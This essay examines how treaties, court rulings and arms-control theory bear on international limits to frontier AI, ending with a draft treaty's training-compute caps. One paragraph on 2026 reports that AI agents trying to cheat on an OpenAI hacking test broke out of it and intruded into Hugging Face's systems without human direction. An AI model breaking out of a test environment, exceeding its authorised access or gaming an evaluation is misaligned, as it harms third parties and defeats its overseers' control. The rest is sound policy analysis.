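# International limits on weapons and dangerous research, and what they imply for frontier AI

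## Sovereignty, treaties and frontier AI

States use international rules to limit the weapons they build or hold and the dangerous research they do. Most of these rules are in treaties, which are written agreements between states that are binding under international law. Governments have used treaties to outlaw biological and chemical weapons, cut stocks of nuclear warheads and keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons programmes. Researchers, officials and, by 2026, many employees of AI companies have asked whether states could limit the most capable AI systems in similar ways.

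A common objection is that such a limit would take away a state's sovereignty. Sovereignty is a state's legal right to govern itself, and with few exceptions, an international rule binds a state only if the state has accepted it. Custom is partly an exception, because a practice so general that states treat it as law can bind a state that never signed a treaty. A few prohibitions, such as the one on genocide, bind every state regardless of what it has signed. Two judgments from the 1920s show how consent works outside these exceptions.

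### The *Wimbledon* and the *Lotus*

The earlier judgment is the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. The Treaty of Versailles, Germany's 1919 peace treaty with the Allies, opened the Kiel Canal in northern Germany to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. In March 1921 the director of canal traffic turned away the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig. He cited neutrality orders that Germany had issued during the war between Poland and Russia. The ship waited eleven days and lost two more going round by the Danish straits. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany over the refusal.

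Germany's boldest argument was that neutrality is a right so essential to a state that Germany could not have signed it away in advance, whatever the treaty said. The Court disagreed. It accepted that a treaty restricts a state's sovereign rights, but held that making one is still a use of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". Similarly, a tenant has less freedom after signing a lease but needed legal capacity to sign it. The Court also pointed to the Suez Canal. Nobody thought that Turkey, then the territorial sovereign, had stopped being a state when it agreed with eight other governments in 1888 to keep the canal open in war and peace, even to the ships of countries at war with Turkey.

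Germany lost, but the Court also said it would read a clause limiting sovereignty narrowly when its meaning was in doubt, though not so narrowly as to contradict its plain terms. Later tribunals have given this presumption less weight. It is still a reason to draft carefully, because a treaty against "dangerous" AI that left the word undefined would encourage each party to choose the interpretation that restricted it least.

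The *Wimbledon* ruling rejects the argument that a sovereign state cannot bind itself on a matter of war and security and remain sovereign. A government may still object on political grounds that a particular promise would restrict its freedom of action too much.

In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide what a state may do when, unlike the state in the *Wimbledon* case, it has made no promise. A French mail steamer, the *Lotus*, had hit a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey needed a rule authorising it to try a foreigner for an act outside its territory. Turkey replied that it needed no authorisation as long as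 no rule prohibited the trial.

The judges divided evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority reasoned that the rules binding on states come from their own free will, as expressed in treaties or generally accepted usages, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers call this the *Lotus* principle. In practice, whoever claims that a limit exists must show it. The International Court of Justice reasoned the same way about weapons in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, when it found that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it.

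No treaty forbids a state to train a large AI model on its own soil, so doing so does not in itself break international law. The general law on the use of force still applies to what the state does with the model, as does its duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to injure foreign states. But those duties concern harm and do not limit how capable a model may be. States would have to agree on such a limit. The later history of the *Lotus* rule is encouraging, because states that disliked the outcome changed it by treaty. Under the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may prosecute after a collision.

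The same judgment also holds that a state may not exercise its power in any form in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Judge Loder, though he dissented, also treated jurisdiction over its own territory as an attribute of a state's sovereignty. So a government that is free to build a data centre also has a right to keep foreign officials out of it, which makes this rule as important for AI as the first.

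### Obligations, inspectors and outside decisions

People who say that a treaty "gives up sovereignty" may mean any of several arrangements, which require quite different things of a government.

The least demanding kind of treaty imposes an obligation without inspections. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, states promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty created no inspectorate to check that they comply. Each government still controls its own laboratories and who enters them.

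A state can accept a duty and still refuse to admit foreign inspectors, because the rule about territory in the *Lotus* judgment makes their entry subject to its separate consent. Most states without nuclear weapons have accepted both the duty and the inspectors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they promise not to acquire such weapons and agree to safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material is not going into bombs. Although these safeguards are intrusive, the government and its operators still control the running of a reactor. An IAEA inspector can measure, take samples and report, but cannot order anyone to shut the plant.

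Supranational authority goes further than either, because a supranational body's decisions bind member states even when they have not agreed to the particular decision. States consent to this when they join. In matters of security, the nearest example is the United Nations Security Council, where nine of the fifteen members can impose sanctions that every UN member must carry out, provided that none of the five permanent members vetoes them. The Council has stronger powers over states than any other existing body, but the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, each have a veto and could block any limit on AI that it tried to impose on them.

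An argument against one of these arrangements often doesn't apply to another. A government that would never let an international board decide which models its companies may train could still promise not to train certain models, and might even let inspectors count its chips. The reverse mistake is common among supporters of limits, who sometimes assume that a signed promise comes with a way to check compliance.

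### Limits accepted and limits imposed

The *Wimbledon* case is an awkward lesson in free commitment, because Germany's duty to open the canal came from a peace treaty it had signed after losing a war, with the Allies threatening to resume fighting if it refused. Schücking (1923), the German judge, dissented. He argued in part that the peace treaties had created exceptional burdens on territory, which he called servitudes, and that a court should read these so that they limited the state's sovereignty as little as possible. The majority did not need to decide whether servitudes existed in international law, because Germany was bound either way.

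Modern law places more weight on how a state's consent was obtained. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter, although the convention allows for obligations imposed on an aggressor. It has no equivalent rule for economic pressure, so a state that signs to escape sanctions has legally accepted the limit, even if it felt it had little choice.

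Victors have often disarmed the defeated. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having submarines and military aircraft. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Such limits can be far stricter than any a state would accept voluntarily, but they last only while the victors are willing to enforce them, and Germany openly abandoned the Versailles restrictions in 1935. States also resent the inequality. In his dissent in the *Lotus* case, Weiss described how Turkey had just freed itself from the capitulations, privileges that had let foreign consuls judge their own nationals on Turkish soil. Turkey was now, he wrote, the equal of other nations, with "no other sovereign than international law".

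Examples of imposed disarmament are poor precedents for limits on frontier AI because they show what inspectors can do in a country that has lost a war. The United States and China are not in that position, so any limit on them will need their consent, even if they later press weaker states to accept it.

### Four kinds of limit

A limit can take several forms. A *ban* forbids an activity, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. A *numerical cap* permits it up to a set quantity. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. A *licence* allows the activity only with permission and on stated conditions. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, for example, requires governments to license private manufacturers of the drugs it covers. *International ownership* transfers the activity from individual countries to a common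 body, as the United States proposed for dangerous atomic work in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

The form of a limit affects how hard it is to check. Under a ban, a single forbidden item proves a breach, whereas a cap requires counting items and agreeing on what counts as one. A licence is more flexible than either, but it needs an official who can judge each application, and such a person may be hard to find for a new technology. Common ownership makes any national facility of the forbidden type suspicious simply because it exists, but it also requires states to trust the common body with what they fear in each other's hands. A treaty can easily combine these forms. An AI treaty could ban one class of system, cap the computing power that goes into others, and leave a national regulator to license whatever falls below the cap.

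### What frontier AI consists of

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Engineers train these models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, are close to random, and run it on huge quantities of text and other data. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the model's output. Further rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks or giving answers that people prefer.

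The total number of arithmetic operations in this process is the model's training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A rough calculation gives the scale. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and in practice a training run might get 40 per cent of that. With 100,000 such chips, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take

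10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The chips alone would draw some 70 megawatts, before cooling and the rest of the equipment. Hardware on this scale needs a data centre, a building or campus full of linked computers, with a power supply to match. It is hard to hide, and only a few firms in the world can make the most advanced chips.

A trained model is a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it exactly and run it on far less hardware than the developer needed to train it. Some companies publish their weights, and they cannot recall them once others have downloaded them. Materials controlled by earlier treaties, such as enriched uranium, cannot be copied. This is probably the most important physical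 difference between those materials and AI, and it favours limits that apply before or during training over limits that apply afterwards.

Development is also concentrated. Most frontier models come from a handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and from Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The American and Chinese governments therefore have legal authority over nearly all of the leading developers. A treaty would need few signatories, but the two most important are rivals.

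### Why states are discussing limits in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) broke out of a hacking test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had directed them to do so. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traced the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model whose agents were trying to cheat on the test, and called it a "warning shot". Outside checking was limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) rests on six days' work at OpenAI by three researchers, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for a review of only the events of 7 to 13 July. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part, more than 1,200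 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter does not mention the intrusion. The signatories worry that companies may soon automate AI research itself, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. Since competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development. They did not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, though by one rough count they made up only about 4 per cent of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A breach at one company does not prove that a treaty would have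 prevented it, and the letter is better evidence of what insiders fear than of what will happen. But no company can supply the international effort the signatories want, and Washington and Beijing have since agreed to a dialogue on AI. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using that term for AI in general.

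## Why rival states accept or refuse limits

Two rivals that both arm may end up no safer from each other, and both have paid for the weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and ask why states so seldom agree to spend less. States might also gain more than money from such agreements. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. He shows that the Nixon administration pursued a mixture of them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

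A government can sign an agreement with a rival it dislikes, but it must expect a better result under the limit than in a race, and it must expect the rival to comply. Game theory is most useful for analyzing the second condition.

### The arms race as a repeated game

Suppose two states have agreed not to build a weapon, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement. If both keep it, each receives a payoff of R for the year. If both race to build the weapon, each receives a smaller payoff, P. If one cheats undetected while the other keeps the agreement, the cheater receives T, which is larger than R, and the honest state receives the lowest payoff of all. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two states that played it only once would both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

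Repetition gives a cheat something to lose. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Let p be the chance each year that the other side detects the cheating, after which both race for good. A state that always keeps the agreement receives R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Call the value of cheating C. The cheat receives T now. By next year the rival has either caught it, leaving it with P every year from then on, or missed it, leaving it where it started:

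C = T + δ[p × P/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)C]

Solving for C gives

C = [T + δpP/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)]

Restraint holds if R/(1 − δ) is at least as large as C. Multiplying out and collecting terms turns this into δp(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R), or

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

Here T − R is the yearly gain from cheating and R − P is the yearly loss once the race begins. Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such payoffs. With δ = 0.9, the required chance of detection is (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 2), or about 11 per cent a year. It is this low because a patient government will not risk many good years for a small gain. With δ = 0.5, the required chance is (0.5 × 2)/(0.5 × 2) = 1, so detection must be certain.

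The discount factor δ can be low because leaders are impatient or because they expect the contest to end soon. A government that expects it to be over in two years has little future cooperation to lose, even if its leaders are patient.

A technology in which a short lead could be decisive makes the agreement even harder to sustain, because it makes T very large. At δ = 0.9, the required detection rate reaches 100 per cent when T is 21. Above that, no rate is high enough, because the cheat keeps its first year's gains even if the rival catches it at the end of the year. The formula also assumes that both sides race on equal terms after detection, but a state that has already won has no reason to fear a race, so the punishment may fail. Some AI researchers expect automating AI research to produce such a lead.

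If they are right, the speed of detection matters as much as its likelihood. Suppose the same impatient government, with its yearly δ of 0.5, faces a check every month instead of every year. Its monthly weight on the future is about 0.944, and a 6 per cent chance of detection each month is enough to deter it. That compounds to about 52 per cent over the year, whereas a single annual check had to be certain to detect a violation. The time that detection and a response take should be compared with the breakout time, the time a state needs to obtain the forbidden capability once it has decided to break the limit. The training run calculated in the previous section lasted 29 days, although collecting the chips for it would take much longer.

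The formula also assumes that someone acts on what inspectors find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect negotiations. If a government responds to only one detected breach in four, the 11 per cent in the example becomes 44 per cent.

### What inspection gives away

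Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse limits because inspections would reveal too much to a rival. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why states refuse, because a state could remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections.

A crude way to model this is to subtract 1.5 from each side's annual payoff when it is inspected. R falls from 3 to 1.5 and T from 5 to 3.5, since a cheat must also admit inspectors, while P stays at 1 because nobody inspects during a race. The gain from cheating is still 2, but the loss from ending the agreement shrinks to 0.5 a year. At δ = 0.9 the required detection rate becomes (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 44 per cent. Inspectors therefore have to be four times as likely to detect cheating just to offset the burden of inspection. If that burden exceeds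 roughly 1.8 a year, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

In Coe and Vaynman's own model the cost takes a different form. One state may arm and the other watches it, with the option of responding by sanctions, attack or an arms build-up of its own. In each period, trying to arm costs the first state k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the watching state notices it with probability τ. The first state can be trusted not to arm secretly if

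δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the value the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, W is the first state's position once it has the new weapon, and V is its position after punishment. The left side is the largest reward the first state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is its expected gain from cheating.

This sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies already meet it, the states need no inspectors. If they don't, the first state must open up, and τ then also has a maximum, the security requirement. Above that maximum, the watching state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other than to keep the deal. No agreement is possible when the minimum is higher than the maximum.

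If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could make a deal even about a decisive weapon that one of them could build quickly. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of the attempt at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. It would be no worse off militarily, and both states would have saved the cost of racing until then. The case of T = 21 came out differently because the simple game gives every cheating state a year before its rival can respond. But this result holds only if the honest state can respond as well as if it had never signed. A country that had let its AI research teams disperse, or had never built the data centres, would start from further behind.

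Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three settings, one of which is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, chiefly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, an agency that both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam's life. The CIA, which was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, had penetrated the inspection teams, and captured recordings show his officials discussing whether inspectors' requests endangered the regime. The United States mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this conflict between transparency and security. That is probably too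 strong, because Congress had made Saddam's removal official American policy in 1998.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies could see it. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since a factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers. Britain refused inspection because its Admiralty feared exposing stocks of war material that had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and ministers worried that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

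The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed the SALT I agreements in 1972, after satellites had improved. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that their own government could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides reached agreement once they settled on narrower access.

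By Coe and Vaynman's count, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off clearly troubled negotiators in all three settings, but that doesn't show that it usually decides the outcome. The naval evidence is also ambiguous. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, and cite the historian Robert Kaufman's view that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. The Admiralty had expected spies to miss small excesses and catch large ones, and 20 per cent falls somewhere between the two.

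### Telling military from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. Nearly all weapons technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so the label alone predicts little. Vaynman and Volpe replace it with two scales.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether the two uses develop separately, how states deploy it, and how fast someone could convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, the parties need more monitoring. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies,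 counting some more than once because they changed over time, for a total of 29 cases.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets after 1970; early satellites. Best prospects: few obstacles to checking. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Limits possible, with states relying on their own intelligence or on restricted visits. |
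| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology. Limits possible, often with intrusive inspection. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements. |

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is the only agreement in the bottom right-hand corner. Space technology later moved there. In 1967 American officials could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the late 1970s a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite could repair or wreck it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

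Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I. In a separate study, Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the Soviet Union's decision to move its missiles into underground silos, which looked nothing like a civilian launch site. Both changes happened within a few years, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone which mattered more.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies that states fail to limit. Inspectors may be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, which could reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. They suggest that states might do better to regulate how others use AI than what AI they possess, although violations would then be noticed only after the damage was done. Their prediction is an extrapolation, because they classified only weapons and weapon platforms, not the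 technologies that support them. Later work nevertheless supports both of their reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, which ties military and civilian AI more closely together. It also notes that inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell two outwardly identical missiles apart by their neutron emissions. No measurement of an AI model yet gives evidence that experts would accept as readily.

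AI's place on the first scale depends on what a treaty limits. A ban on *military* AI would require inspectors to judge what a system is for. A cap on the training compute of every model would avoid this, because any run above the cap would break it, whatever the model was for. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles. This would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles alone, but it would have deprived their economies of lorries. A general cap on AI would also sacrifice civilian benefits, and the loss would grow as models became more useful.

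Such a cap would not reduce integration. The data centres that train models may also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, and an inspector inside one might learn about all of them. Frontier AI under a general cap would therefore resemble warships and aircraft more than cyber weapons, provided that outsiders could distinguish a large training run from other heavy computing. Technical methods may limit what else inspectors learn, but for now governments have good reason to worry about admitting them.

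### Whether states keep costly promises

Lawyers and political scientists also disagree about how states behave after they have signed. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) start from the view that states generally keep their treaties. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, since nobody knows how to count compliance. It is unclear, for example, whether Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should offset its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The opposite view, that states keep promises only when it suits them, is equally hard to test.

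States have practical reasons to comply with treaties they have signed. Officials have little time, and following an existing rule takes less work than reconsidering it every month. An official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who expect to follow the rule. Governments also shape treaties to fit their interests before they sign, and the negotiations sometimes change how they see those interests. When states do lapse, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, a government's inability to carry out its duty, or social and economic changes beyond its control, rather than a decision to cheat. They recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

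Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply but deny that this is strong evidence about enforcement. They compare states to school orchestras that have cut their rehearsals but may still make few mistakes, because they have switched to easier pieces. Governments may likewise choose treaties that they can keep without effort. The important measure is a treaty's *depth*, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

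In their own repeated game about tariffs, each country would charge 100 per cent without an agreement, and each punishes a violation by returning to high tariffs for some time. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 per cent cut. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty.

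The record of arms control partly supports them. The SALT I interim agreement froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II would have allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, the rules did become more demanding, and governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, can authorise retaliation unless every member objects, whereas under the earlier system the accused country alone could block it.

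Late Cold War agreements fit this argument less well. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles and START cut warheads by about 40 per cent, yet neither treaty formally provided for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was itself changing, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This is more convincing for START, signed in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, than for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987.

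If the United States and China agreed to train no model with more compute than today's largest, the limit would be deep, because companies in both countries plan to go further. On the reasoning of Chayes and Chayes, most breaches would be unintended. The parties might disagree about whether later rounds of training count towards the total, or more efficient methods might make the figure obsolete. A government might also fail to notice what a company on its territory was doing. This last risk is serious for AI because, according to *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. The remedies would be precise definitions, regular revision and help for regulators.

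Downs and colleagues would expect the two governments either to refuse this limit or to weaken it until it exceeded anything their companies planned to train. High compliance with the weakened version would then prove very little. If the governments did sign the strict version, some deliberate cheating would follow unless each expected a response harsh enough to cancel the gain. Chayes and Chayes would also ask for transparency, as would Downs and colleagues, but Chayes and Chayes put more trust in discovering violations and discussing them, while Downs and colleagues think discovery deters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. It seems safer to plan on the second view when governments would be giving up this much. They would still need good definitions and competent regulators, if only so that each could tell whether a rival had made a mistake or chosen to cheat.

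## What is limited: weapons, materials, purposes and computing power

A treaty limit has to apply to something that the parties can define and, preferably, count. Negotiators have tried limiting types of rifle, the total tonnage of warships, the explosive yield of nuclear tests and the purposes for which states hold chemicals. Each limit left something out, and states often went on to build or use what it didn't cover.

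### New rifles at The Hague

In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited other governments to a peace conference at The Hague, mainly to stop the growth of armaments. His government proposed that armies and fleets adopt no new firearms, no new explosives and no powder stronger than they already had. Wehberg (1921), in *Limitation of Armaments*, describes a Dutch-Russian motion at the 1899 conference that would have held states to their existing rifles for five years, allowing only improvements that changed neither type nor calibre. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, asked which improvements would amount to a new type, and who had the authority to decide. An honest state would have to show each new model to the other powers and ask for their consent. Ten states voted against the motion, including every great power except Russia.

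Russia also proposed that a rifle weigh at least 4 kilograms, fire its bullet at no more than 720 metres a second, and fire no more than 25 shots a minute. Schwarzhoff replied that six armies, including his own, already had lighter rifles. The rate of fire depended on the soldier's training as well as the mechanism. The speed of the bullet depended on the powder, which the delegates had just voted to leave unregulated. Only three other states supported Russia.

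The conference did agree on three narrower bans, which appear in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Final Act Of the International Peace Conference*. They covered explosives dropped from balloons, bullets that expand in the body, and projectiles whose only object was to spread asphyxiating gas. The conference left new rifles and naval guns for governments to study. The gas ban did not cover the first large gas attack of the First World War, at Ypres in April 1915, because German troops used no projectiles. They opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. A separate Hague rule against poison was harder to evade.

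### Tons of warship

Battleships were easier to define than rifles because there were few of them and each had a known size. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, according to the official text published by the British foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1924). The parties also had to define tonnage, and settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel, so that a navy whose ships had to cross oceans would not use up its allowance on fuel.

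The copy of the treaty in the National Library of New Zealand defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns above 8 inches. The United States tried to extend the ratio to smaller warships but failed, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, so the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies then built cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. Britain wanted seventy cruisers to police its empire but could not afford that many of that size, and it argued for lower limits in 1927 and 1930.

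Carriers were a larger gap. The treaty capped them, but navies had hardly any, so the caps left room to build. According to the US Navy's history of the treaty, each country could also convert two existing capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* this way. Both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, by which time Japan had left the treaty. The Washington limits stopped a race in battleships, but they could not hold naval power constant once aircraft began to matter more than heavy guns.

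### Kilotons and purposes

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the explosive yield of underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not limit the number of smaller tests, and designers could test a large warhead at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield. In the late 1980s, more than ten years after both sides began observing the limit, the United States started to deploy the W88, a warhead with a yield of about 475 kilotons by public estimates.

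The other side also had to infer the yield from earthquake sensors. Rock at the main Soviet test site carried shocks better than rock in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaches it had probably not committed. The two governments had foreseen some trouble of this kind and had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

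The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 restricts chemicals by purpose as well as quantity, because industry uses many poisons in huge quantities. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. This rule covers new poisons without anyone having to foresee them. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the treaty's lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection did not yet include it, but possessing it as a weapon was already illegal.

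The weakness is that intention is invisible until someone acts. Syria could lawfully own chlorine after it joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. The convention also permits some chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The parties decided only in 2021 that police may not spray chemicals of that kind.

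A purpose rule would be even harder to apply to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe that the same model can do legal work, prepare phishing attacks and help design proteins on the same day, and an inspector would see no change. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote this part of their article.) The objection is weaker against a treaty that counts chips regardless of their use. Dodge and Hochberg say that ceilings on chip use would not work either, but they want the United States to deny advanced chips to China, which requires tracking where the chips go. They admit that buyers often evade current export controls.

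### Training compute in the Scher draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which regards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while existing AI stays in use.

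The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits therefore help determine what is banned, as intention does in the chemical convention. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose to limit training compute instead. Besides the visibility of large data centres and the small number of chipmakers, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives two reasons for this choice: compute can be measured, and a supplier can refuse to sell it.

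| What the draft limits | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a model | below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |
| Post-training | above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Chips in one cluster | above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored sites |

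An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Post-training means further training of a finished model, and the draft extends the term to any training of a model that existed before the treaty. Without this extension, anyone could download a powerful open model and keep training it. By the paper's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025.

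Chips perform more operations a second when they use less precise numbers, so the draft treaty counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they share a task. The treaty's technical body could exempt activities such as medical AI and self-driving cars. The draft pairs these limits with a research ban, because better methods would otherwise make up for the missing compute.

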